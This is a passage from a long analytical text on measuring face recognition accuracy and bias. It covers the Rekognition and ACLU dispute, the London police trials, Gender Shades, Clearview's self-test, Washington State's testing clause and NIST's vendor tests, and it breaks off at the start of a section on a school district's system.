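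The only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used neither the 80% nor the 99% threshold in dispute. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its spokesperson told Gizmodo for *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined by its only known police client*. The software returned the five most similar faces for each search, and deputies did not see the similarity scores, according to a Washington Post investigation described by Business Insider. At five faces per search, a search for all 535 members of Congress would have returned 2,675 faces, all of them wrong if no member was in the file.

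The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have discarded. But neither the ACLU's test nor Amazon's measured how often deputies catch the software's mistakes.

Amazon also has a fair argument that no single default suits every customer. A wrong face in a family photo album does little harm, while a threshold of 99 would leave out many pictures that belong there. Customers know their own photographs better than Amazon does, and AWS tells them to collect pairs of them, label each pair as a match or a non-match, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied.

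However, a company that sets a default can expect many customers to leave it alone. Amazon also knew this customer was a sheriff's office, and POGO found that Amazon had helped the office design how it used the software. A vendor should therefore have to show that its default is acceptable for every use for which it sells the product. A buyer who changes the default should have to justify the new setting. For police use, it would be simpler to have no default. The software would not search until the buyer had entered a threshold, and the vendor would have to supply both error rates for that threshold.

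Wood thought the government could reasonably set the confidence level for police. That would make it a public decision, but a legal minimum of 99 would not work across products, because each vendor scores matches on its own scale. A rule would have to limit error rates and have each vendor show which score meets the limits.

Amazon told Gizmodo that police who set the threshold below 99% were not using the software irresponsibly. It later published guidelines that called for a threshold of 99% whenever police used the software for identification. By October 2024 AWS had a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations. AWS still recommends 99% where accuracy is important.

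The ACLU had a second objection that no threshold could meet, which was that police would use the software to track protesters and immigrants.

### Eight correct matches or one error in a thousand

London's Metropolitan Police tried live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched the last six trials from the control room and the street. Fussey and Murray (2019) state in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* that they had outside funding, although news reports described their study as commissioned by the police.

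The system raised 46 alarms in those six trials, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them. Officers in the control room rejected 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26. Four got away, usually into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had misidentified 14 of them and correctly identified 8.

The Met preferred to compare the matches with the total number of faces processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%, according to Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Duncan Ball, a senior officer, said the force was "extremely disappointed" with the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". The Met had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply.

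The formula for the share of alarms that are right shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose that all 34 alarms without a confirmed match were false, and that they made up 0.1% of the faces. The cameras must then have processed about 34,000 faces, and the share of alarms that were right is

8 ÷ (8 + 34,000 × 0.001) = 8 ÷ 42 = 19%

Thirty-four false alarms are few compared with 34,000 faces but many compared with 8 correct alarms.

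Four different percentages can come out of the same trials, depending on what one counts:

| Calculation | Result | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all faces processed | 0.1% wrong | A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a false alarm |
| Confirmed matches among all alarms | 8 of 42, or 19% right | An officer who has just received an alarm |
| Confirmed matches among completed stops | 8 of 22, or 36% right | Anyone judging whether the stops were justified |
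| Alarms that officers rejected | 16 of 42, or 38% | A manager planning the control room's work |

The 19% is a minimum because, as Fussey and Murray point out, nobody checked the identities of the 20 people whose matches officers rejected or whom they lost, so some of those alarms may have been correct. If all 20 were, the share would be 67%, although that is very unlikely. *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent* (Davies, 2019) therefore goes beyond the evidence in its headline, since identity checks proved 14 of the 42 alarms wrong, which is a third.

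The Met also told Davies that a human always made the final decision to stop someone. This offers limited reassurance, because officers judged the match credible in all 22 completed stops and were wrong in 14. Fussey and Murray called officers' judgement of matches "extremely unreliable" and also criticised a presumption that officers should intervene.

None of the four percentages measures how often the system missed people on the watchlist. To count those misses, the Met had the system also search for police officers and technical staff on a separate "blue" watchlist. When the Met began using the system regularly in 2020, it said the system identified 70% of watchlisted people whose faces the cameras captured and falsely flagged one person in 1,000, according to Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*.

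The Met also changed the conditions during the trials. Its watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, it switched to a reportedly better algorithm in 2017, and it installed new cameras before the last two trials. Some planners argued for longer watchlists because they expected more matches. Fussey and Murray found no direct relationship between watchlist length and the number of matches, and more matches are not an improvement if most of them are wrong.

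### Big Brother Watch and South Wales Police

The British campaign group Big Brother Watch started this argument in 2018, a year before the Essex report. It said 98% of the Met's matches were wrong, according to ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"*. It later applied the same method to South Wales Police and counted 2,825 false matches among 3,140 matches, or 90%.

Academics from Cardiff University who evaluated the South Wales trials counted an alarm as false if the operator judged it to be wrong. Fussey and Murray applied this definition to London and got the 38% in the table. But the definition counts a wrong alarm as a correct match if the operator believes it. Other evaluators, including the Met, divide false alarms by the number of faces scanned. Judging the risk to a passer-by requires this number, because the 2,825 false alarms in South Wales would be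 a rate of 0.1% if the cameras had scanned 2.8 million faces, but 1% if they had scanned 280,000.

Big Brother Watch accuses the Met of using its measure to make the system look more accurate than it is. One of its examples is a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alarms and one correct one. By the Met's measure, the false alarm rate was 0.08%, although 87.5% of the alarms were wrong. The group is right that a force could scan 100,000 people, find nobody and still report a tiny error rate. But the Met's measure is standard, and it is better for comparing sites because it does not depend on how many wanted people walk past, so the public needs both figures.

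In May 2023, Big Brother Watch reported that 85% of all the Met's matches since 2016 had been false. Its list contains 150 false matches and 27 correct ones, and 95 of the false ones came from the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. For deployments from January 2022 to May 2023, the same list has 3 false matches out of 19. The group disputes some of the matches the Met recorded as correct, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the 85% mostly described older trials, and a reader in 2023 could easily have taken it for the system's current performance.

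### The laboratory's test and the thresholds

In March 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published a test of the software that the Met and South Wales Police were using. It covered searches of live video, stored images and photographs that officers take on a phone. At the setting the police used for live video, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it falsely flagged at worst about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at that setting.

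The threshold was set to 0.6, the default, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The finding about ethnicity may not hold at other thresholds. The Alan Turing Institute's workshop summary, *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), notes that the threshold and the surroundings can affect who gets flagged. In the laboratory's later test of the Police National Database software, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 brought back false alarms at very unequal rates.

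A police force therefore cannot quote the 2023 results after it changes the threshold or the software. The Metropolitan Police said its policy documents on live face recognition were under annual review in early 2026, with new versions due by March. The police have also tested a live system from another supplier, Corsight, and Science & Technology in Policing (2026) published that test in March. The 2023 results do not cover the Corsight system.

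### London's figures up to 2026

The Met's newer results are much better than those of the trials. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alarms, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That is about 300 times lower than the rate the Met claimed in 2019. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests. Even if those arrests were the only correct alarms, about 99% of all alarms were right.

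If the Met recorded its false alarms properly, these figures show that most alarms were correct, contrary to the old complaint, and that a passer-by has a very small chance of setting off a false one. The false alarm rate is about 50 times lower than the laboratory's one in 6,000. There are several possible reasons, such as that the watchlists may have had fewer than 10,000 images or that the Met may have raised the threshold. If it did raise the threshold, the system probably also missed more of the people it was looking for, which a count of arrests would not show.

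Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant". Ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely, but they still make some explanations more likely than others. If false alarms affected everyone at the same rate, the Black share of false alarms should be close to the Black share of the faces scanned. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with equal rates only if at least 44% of the people who passed the cameras were Black. About one in seven Londoners is Black. The share may have been higher where the Met put its cameras, and the Met would need to publish an estimate of it to support its claim. The make-up of the watchlist could also explain part of the imbalance, since people are more likely to resemble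 others of the same ethnicity.

Two more recent trials show that a low false alarm rate is weak evidence that a system is useful. In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with only one false match but no arrests directly from the system (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). At Croydon's rate, the rail cameras would have led to about 180 arrests. A single false match cannot explain this difference, but the watchlist, the locations or the officers' response may have been responsible.

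The figures also don't show whether police would have caught the same people anyway, or whether the arrests justify scanning millions of others. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* objects that most of the people flagged in the Met's latest report were not wanted for arrest. Such an alarm can still be correct, because watchlists may include people the police want to find for other reasons. Whether those people belong on the list is a policy question. The courts considered the legality of such deployments separately, in the Bridges case against South Wales Police.

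### What to fix before the results arrive

The buyer, the vendor and whoever will judge the results should agree on five things in writing before the first scan:

- The threshold, together with the exact version of the software. Any published false alarm rate should come with the miss rate at the same threshold.
- The denominator. It is safest to publish the raw counts of faces scanned, alarms, alarms that officers rejected, people they lost and matches that an identity check confirmed or refuted. Anyone can then calculate all four of the percentages from London.
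- The size of the watchlist and the rules for adding people, because a longer list raises the false alarm rate at the same threshold.
- The subgroups, and how many people from each must pass the cameras. To be 95% confident that a group's false alarm rate is below one in 6,000, testers need about 18,000 different people from that group without a false alarm. The police also need an estimate of each group's share of the crowd.
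- Who may change any of this. One named official outside the team that runs the cameras should approve each change and record the date and the reason, and the count should start again from zero.

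## Letting outsiders run their own tests

Written agreements on thresholds and counts help only the people who take part in them, and vendors and police rarely invite their critics. Critics have therefore tested face recognition companies' products without seeing the code or the training photographs. The best known of these tests did not measure identification, and this was Amazon's main argument against the follow-up test.

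### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, offered software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. A customer's program sent a picture over the internet and got back the label "male" or "female". For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru used these services as any customer could.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed suitable photographs. In a widely used US government collection, nearly 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Software that got all of those women wrong could still have scored above 95%. They instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types counted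 as "lighter" and the others as "darker".

The table shows the share of people in each group whose sex the software got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the people but more than 60% of each company's errors.

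The photographs could have caused the difference, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore examined South Africa separately, because its parliament had published consistent portraits of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the roughly 154 darker-skinned women in that group and none of the 27 or so lighter-skinned women. If skin type had made no difference, a split this uneven would have occurred about one time in a thousand.

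This does not prove that skin colour itself confused the software. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that changing only the skin colour in photographs had little effect. The cause matters to an engineer fixing the software, but darker-skinned women get worse results whatever the cause.

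### The follow-up of 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
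| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies from the first test had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini attributed this to the companies being named publicly. This is plausible, since IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had also improved without being named.

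A company can also improve its score by tuning its software to the test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given the companies the photographs, which makes this less likely. But their paper contained enough detail for a company to collect a similar set from the parliaments' websites.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Suppose a program labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong, but is highly confident about only 60 of them and gets 2 of those wrong. Its maker can truthfully report an error rate of 3.3% by leaving out the other 40 women. A vendor that reports errors this way should also report how many people it left out.

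### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who had responded on Amazon's behalf to the ACLU's test on members of Congress, also responded to the follow-up the day after it came out. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, he argued that the researchers had tested the wrong task on an old version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. He also wrote that Amazon could not reproduce their results.

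In April 2019, 26 researchers published an open letter in reply, defending the study and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

Wood objected that the researchers had tested the wrong task, because classifying a face and matching two faces are separate features with different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed, calling the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". The researchers replied that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

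Amazon was right that an error rate for sex labels doesn't establish how often software makes false matches. Buolamwini and Gebru had written that further work was needed to see whether the gaps extended to identification. Buolamwini (2019) went further in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, pointing out that a guess at a person's sex is right half the time, whereas software that searches thousands or millions of faces has much longer odds. This shows that identification is harder to guess, but it doesn't show that software does it badly.

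Later evidence also complicates the researchers' reply. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that photographs with a wrong sex label were less likely to produce false matches with strangers, but people whose photographs got a mix of right and wrong labels were more likely to be missed. NIST's December 2019 study found unequal false match rates in most algorithms, but it did not test Rekognition.

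The follow-up was therefore a good reason to demand a test of Rekognition's face matching by skin type and sex, but it could not replace that test. It was a good test of the sex classifier, which Amazon also sold.

Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test and two months before the paper appeared. The tested version was out of date when the paper was published, but customers had been using it in August. Any published test of an online service has this problem, because the vendor can replace the software at any time. As with Visionics' updates after the 2000 test, only another test could show whether the new version was better.

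Wood offered some evidence that it was. Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. With about 1,000 women per group, an error rate anywhere near 31% would have been obvious. The two results do not contradict each other, since they came from different versions and different photographs. But Wood gave no error rates, and the open letter objected to Amazon's sorting people by ethnicity, because skin colour varies widely within an ethnic group.

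Wood complained that he did not know which confidence threshold the audit had used, and that results were much different at the recommended level. IBM's two error rates show how much the threshold can matter, and Raji and Buolamwini accepted that future audits should examine it. But Amazon recommended 99% for police matching faces, and Wood named no level for sex classification. Amazon also could not assume that police followed its advice, and the signatories cited the Washington County sheriff's office as one that did not.

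Michael Punke, Amazon's head of public policy, wrote in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that outside groups had refused to publish their data and test settings. The signatories answered that anyone who accepted the licence terms could get the photographs, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not accept them, had obtained comparable results by following the published method. If so, Amazon could have done the same. Punke's objection has since become stronger. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, says in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it no longer shares the photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them. It has instead released the original outputs of the companies' software, which researchers can use to check the calculations but not to run the same test on new software.

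### Could Amazon have gone to NIST?

An official test of face matching would have settled much of this. *Questions for Charles H. Romine* (2019), NIST's written answers to Congress, states that Microsoft had submitted algorithms to the agency's vendor test and Amazon had not.

Amazon's explanation changed slightly. Wood first wrote that NIST tested "a simple computer vision model" in isolation, while Rekognition combined several models and data systems (quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*). In the version of the post updated on 1 February 2019, he argued instead that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's cloud. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, was not persuaded. She told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2020 that Amazon was a multibillion-dollar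 company that had "managed some other pretty incredible feats".

Microsoft's entry shows that a company with an online service can submit an algorithm for testing. But Amazon's objection was reasonable, because an algorithm prepared for NIST may differ from the service that customers use, so a good NIST score may not show how well that service works. Daniel Castro of ITIF suggested at the same hearing that Congress tell NIST to test cloud services too, and Punke also supported such tests.

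Testing the live service would also require NIST to send its photographs, which come from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, to a vendor's computers. This would expose private pictures and let the vendor see the test images. NIST could avoid most of this by using photographs of volunteers and replacing them after each round, but that would be expensive for a programme in which only three full-time employees ran the vendor tests in 2019.

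Other outsiders tested Amazon's cloud software. In 2017 the consultancy Novetta found that Rekognition correctly identified about 90% of people when searching fairly small databases, according to Biometric Update's *Novetta whitepaper analyzes Amazon facial recognition service*. In October 2023 the accredited laboratory iBeta (2023) tested a Rekognition feature that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, together with the cloud software behind it. Neither test replaced a NIST comparison by skin type and sex, but both show that outsiders could test software that runs in the cloud. Amazon's reason for avoiding one particular test therefore did not excuse it from arranging another.

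### Clearview's test of itself

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and sold police a tool for searching them. Outsiders could not buy access and test it as they had tested Rekognition. In October 2019 the company assembled a panel of a former chief judge of New York State, a technologist and an urban policy analyst. The panel searched for 834 members of Congress and the Texas and California legislatures, and reported that Clearview was 100% accurate. It described its method as basically the one the ACLU had used on Rekognition.

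The ACLU called the report absurd. The ACLU's own test had used people who were presumably not on file, whereas Clearview's database already held pictures of the politicians. The ACLU asked what would happen when the police searched for someone who was not in the database.

The objection is correct, because the two tests measured opposite errors. If all 834 searches succeeded, we can be 95% confident that Clearview missed fewer than 0.4% of politicians like these. But most crime suspects don't have many clear photographs online, as politicians do. The test also didn't measure the false alarm rate. To follow the ACLU's method, the panel could have removed the legislators' photographs from the database and searched again.

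In 2021 Clearview submitted its algorithm to NIST and scored well. This was much better evidence, since NIST chose the photographs and measured both false matches and missed matches. But NIST did not test searches of Clearview's own collection, where a suspect may have thousands of lookalikes.

### What makes a test independent

A tester with no stake in the result is hard to find. Gebru worked at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* appeared, and Microsoft had the lowest error rate of the three companies. Buolamwini campaigned against police use of face recognition and asked Congress for a moratorium in 2019. Some signatories of the open letter worked for Amazon's competitors, and Bengio advised Microsoft, according to GeekWire.

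These ties are a reason to check the work, but they did not determine the results. A dermatologist who did not work for the companies graded the skin types, and each label from the software was either right or wrong. Microsoft's own software still had an error rate above 20% for darker-skinned women. Rivals could repeat the test, and two of the tested companies did.

Clearview chose the panel that tested its product, and outsiders could not repeat the panel's searches because they had no access to the product. Hiring respected people does not solve this problem if the company also influences what they test. A test paid for by the vendor can still be useful if the tester chooses the photographs and the measure of error, the vendor cannot block publication, and an opponent can run the test again.

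NIST meets most of these conditions. Its employees design the tests, run them and write the reports, and companies take no part in the analysis. But outsiders cannot repeat a test that uses NIST's private photographs, so they have to trust the agency. A city that wants a second opinion needs another way to test the system.

### Three ways to get access

| Means of access | What it can show | Main limits |
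|---|---|---|
| Public records request | What happened when an agency used the system | Agencies can delay, and may not have kept records |
| Ordinary use of a public interface | How the software handles photographs the tester chooses | Covers only products on open sale; the vendor can change the terms |
| Legal duty to open the system | How a product that outsiders cannot buy handles those photographs | Depends on the wording of the law and on someone to run the tests |

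Records requests provide evidence from real use, such as the Tampa police logs. They don't let outsiders test a system on new photographs, and they generally apply only to public bodies. Buolamwini described how 134 tenants opposed a landlord's plan to put face recognition on the doors of a Brooklyn housing complex. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, yet the landlord had not asked the supplier, StoneLock, for error rates by group. StoneLock told tenants that 40 of the hundred largest companies used its technology, but this did not show how well it worked on the tenants.

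Testing through a public interface is quick and cheap, as the ACLU's $12.33 test using photos of members of Congress showed. It also lets several groups check each other's results. But testers may break a vendor's terms of service or risk a claim under the US anti-hacking law. They see only the software's output, not what an officer does with it. The method works best on companies that sell openly, so it can put more pressure on Amazon than on a secretive company that sells only to police.

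A legal duty could close that gap, and combining records with outside tests would be better still. The records could show which version and threshold the police use, and testers could then try those settings on photographs of people like the ones the police search for.

### Washington State's testing clause

GeekWire reported that Microsoft supported a 2019 bill in Washington's state legislature that would have made sellers open their face recognition software to outside testers. Amazon hesitated because of that requirement, according to TechRadar's *Amazon offers suggestions on facial recognition guidance*, although the company was publicly calling for federal legislation and standard tests.

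The state passed a different law in March 2020, which took effect in July 2021. Under it, state and local agencies that use face recognition must require their vendors to provide an interface or another technical means of testing. Outsiders can then run "legitimate, independent, and reasonable" tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups, for example by skin tone, sex, age or disability. If a test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

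This puts a duty on the seller without making the seller run the test. It has several limits:

- The law covers agencies' suppliers, so it would not have helped tenants with a private landlord.
- It doesn't define a legitimate or reasonable test, and a tester whom the vendor turns away has no obvious remedy.
- The vendor chooses the means of access, which may be slow or may not match what the police use.
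- It sets no maximum error rate, and a vendor can dispute whether a difference is "material" or "unfair".
- It provides no money for testers and does not require anyone to publish the results.

There is little public evidence that outsiders have used the clause. One possible reason is that nobody is required to run tests. Another is that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, whose services researchers already knew how to test, all stepped back from selling face recognition to police in June 2020, a year before the law took effect. The clause mattered most for the remaining police suppliers, but a researcher would first have to find out which agency used which product.

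### Secrecy, security and misuse

Vendors can object that testing would reveal trade secrets. Whittaker told Congress that companies already hide behind such claims, which leaves the public unable to check their accuracy figures. A test like *Gender Shades* needs only photographs and the software's answers, not its code or training data. Someone who collects enough answers might be able to imitate the product, but a vendor can limit the number of searches and make testers sign an agreement not to copy it. The agreement should still let testers publish the error rates.

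Security is a more serious concern, because a criminal could use unlimited access to find a disguise that defeats the software. Washington's law doesn't require vendors to increase the risk of cyberattacks or disclose proprietary data, but it makes them responsible for minimising these risks when they provide access. A vendor therefore can't fairly cite hackers as a reason to refuse all tests. It could give vetted testers a separate account and withhold the details of a newly found weakness until the weakness is fixed.

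Open access to a tool like Clearview's would also let a stalker identify a stranger. Testers can avoid this by using the same algorithm on a closed set of volunteers' photographs. They would then learn less about how it performs on billions of web pictures, so they might still need to run a few supervised searches of the real database.

The people in the test photographs need protection too. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits of face recognition can harm the groups they are meant to protect. After *Gender Shades*, for example, IBM built a more diverse collection from pictures that people had posted on the photo site Flickr without knowing that a company would use them this way. Asking for consent would prevent this, but it makes large and varied collections harder to assemble.

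Washington's law requires a tester who finds an unfair difference to give the vendor the method and data in enough detail to reproduce the test in full. This is fair to the vendor, which may otherwise be unable to find the fault or contest the result. But it also lets the vendor tune its software to those exact photographs. A tester could hold back photographs of a second set of volunteers to check whether the repair works on people the vendor has not seen.

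## Limiting what a test score may be used to claim

A buyer that cannot arrange its own test can look up how a vendor's software performed in NIST's tests. The agency has tested face recognition continuously since 2017, and vendors quote its results in press releases and sales meetings. The scores are usually reliable, but people often use them to support claims about products, places or groups of people that NIST did not test.

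### How the continuing test works

The vendor tests of 2000 and 2002 each gave companies one chance to take part. Developers can now submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page that the agency updated in 2025. NIST runs the software on its own collections of photographs.

In the verification branch of the test, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that very few pairs of strangers match, such as one in a million for visa photographs, and then measures how many pairs of photographs of the same person the algorithm rejects. It repeats this with other pictures, including mugshots taken many years apart and webcam images from border crossings. For the identification branch, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported results on a main collection of 26.6 million photographs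 of 12.3 million people.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, count sixteen editions of the verification results between June 2017 and March 2020, about one every two months. But NIST stopped accepting algorithms in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2025 it put the tests on hold for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

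In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm was among the top performers in identification. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the algorithm came first in every mugshot scenario, including searches of 12 million people, and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than the company's 2025 entry. The best algorithms of 2023 had left little room to improve on mugshots. For the visa photographs, a buyer needs to know the actual error rates, because a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

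### The best algorithm and the one an agency bought

A record score applies only to the algorithm that earned it, and most agencies use a different one. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, the think tank that had sided with Amazon over *Gender Shades*, notes that the best verification algorithms failed to match two photos of the same person less than 1% of the time for Black women and for white men, while the worst failed up to 99% of the time. Some of the entries came from small research groups and had never been used outside the laboratory.

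Even a vendor that improves quickly can remain far behind the leaders. In January 2026 a new algorithm moved Entrust from 289th to 178th place at matching visa photographs with border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The same algorithm ranked 131st in a comparison that used border kiosk photographs. Customers still running the previous version did not benefit from the improvement.

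NIST lists only two algorithms per developer and drops older ones from the current edition. An agency that has not updated its software for years may have to search old editions for the software's score. The agency must also check that it bought the version NIST tested, because NIST may have tested a prototype.

San Diego shows how easily a test score can be confused with performance in use. Law enforcement agencies there searched a database of 1.8 million mugshots 25,102 times in 2018 but did not track how well the searches worked. ITIF estimated that one of the best algorithms would have produced only 13 false positives and 33 misses if half of the people searched for were in the database. That estimate would apply to San Diego only if its agencies had bought that algorithm and taken photographs as good as those in NIST's tests.

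### The demographic study of 2019

In a study NIST published in December 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, and photographs from immigration benefit applications and border crossings. Grother and colleagues applied the same threshold to everyone, as nearly all real systems do. Many earlier studies compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides differences in those rates.

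False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the immigration applications, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches and Eastern Europeans the fewest. Several algorithms from China instead had few false matches for East Asians, which suggests that the training photographs matter, although the study did not investigate causes. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

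However, six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks) supplied identification algorithms whose differences in false alarms were too small for NIST to detect. More accurate algorithms also tended to have smaller differences.

### Proof of bias or proof that good systems avoid it

Civil-liberties groups emphasised the large differences. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, reported in *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) that false positives were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and repeated its call for a global moratorium. Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU of Massachusetts, concluded that face recognition algorithms "across the board" were not ready for use. Jay Stanley of the ACLU called the technology "flawed and biased" in a statement that The Next Web (2019) printed. But he added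 that it enabled surveillance whether or not it was accurate, an argument on which NIST's data have no bearing.

ITIF and the Security Industry Association, a trade group, emphasised the exceptions. Parker (2020) argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, written for the association, that the lack of detectable demographic differences in some algorithms' results casts doubt on claims that bias is inherent in the technology. Parker's argument is correct and refutes the phrase "across the board".

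But ITIF went too far in writing that "the most accurate identification algorithms" had undetectable differences. NIST reported this for only one of the ten top algorithms ITIF examined, NEC-3. Another of the ten was NEC-2, which ITIF described as the best in an earlier NIST report. Gerchick and Cagle (2024) point out in an ACLU article that NEC-2 falsely matched Black men more than three times as often as white men at various thresholds. High accuracy therefore did not guarantee equal error rates, even among one company's algorithms.

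ITIF's first example also concerned the wrong error. It found that 17 leading verification algorithms failed to recognize Black women and white men at similar rates, but the study's main result was about false matches. ITIF's next comparison covered false matches but left out Black women. It reported that, at a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 algorithms kept the rate at or below 0.03% for Black men, Asian men and white women.

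Parker gives figures for another of ITIF's 17 algorithms, from Imperial College London. Its false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, ten times and 2.5 times the rate for white men. Parker considers these rates very low in absolute terms, and they are for a single comparison at a door, but a search involves many comparisons. Suppose a camera compares each passer-by with 1,000 photographs of people from the same demographic group. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% for a white man, 22% for a Black man and 63% for a Black woman. No sensible owner would use the threshold that produced these rates for such a search, and a real watchlist would be more mixed. A stricter threshold would reduce all three rates, but the relative difference could well remain.

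Parker is more convincing about causes. One of the most accurate verification algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia but 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic groups he considers closely related to Somalis. He suspects that how the pictures were taken, or labelling errors, explain part of the difference. So the study is strong evidence that some groups had more false matches in these photographs, but it does little to show that skin colour or ancestry alone was responsible.

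One can conclude that most of the algorithms had unequal false match rates in 2019 and a few did not, so the burden is on the seller of any particular product to show which kind it is. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. They also noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference would be tolerable in any use of biometrics. ITIF complained, with some justification, that many critics who call the technology too inaccurate won't say how accurate it would need to be.

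### Lockport's hot list

In January 2020 the school district of Lockport, New York, switched on a face recognition system called AEGIS in all its schools. It compared the face of everyone who passed the cameras with a "hot list" that included suspended staff and sex offenders. The manufacturer, SN Technologies, had previously sold mostly to casinos.

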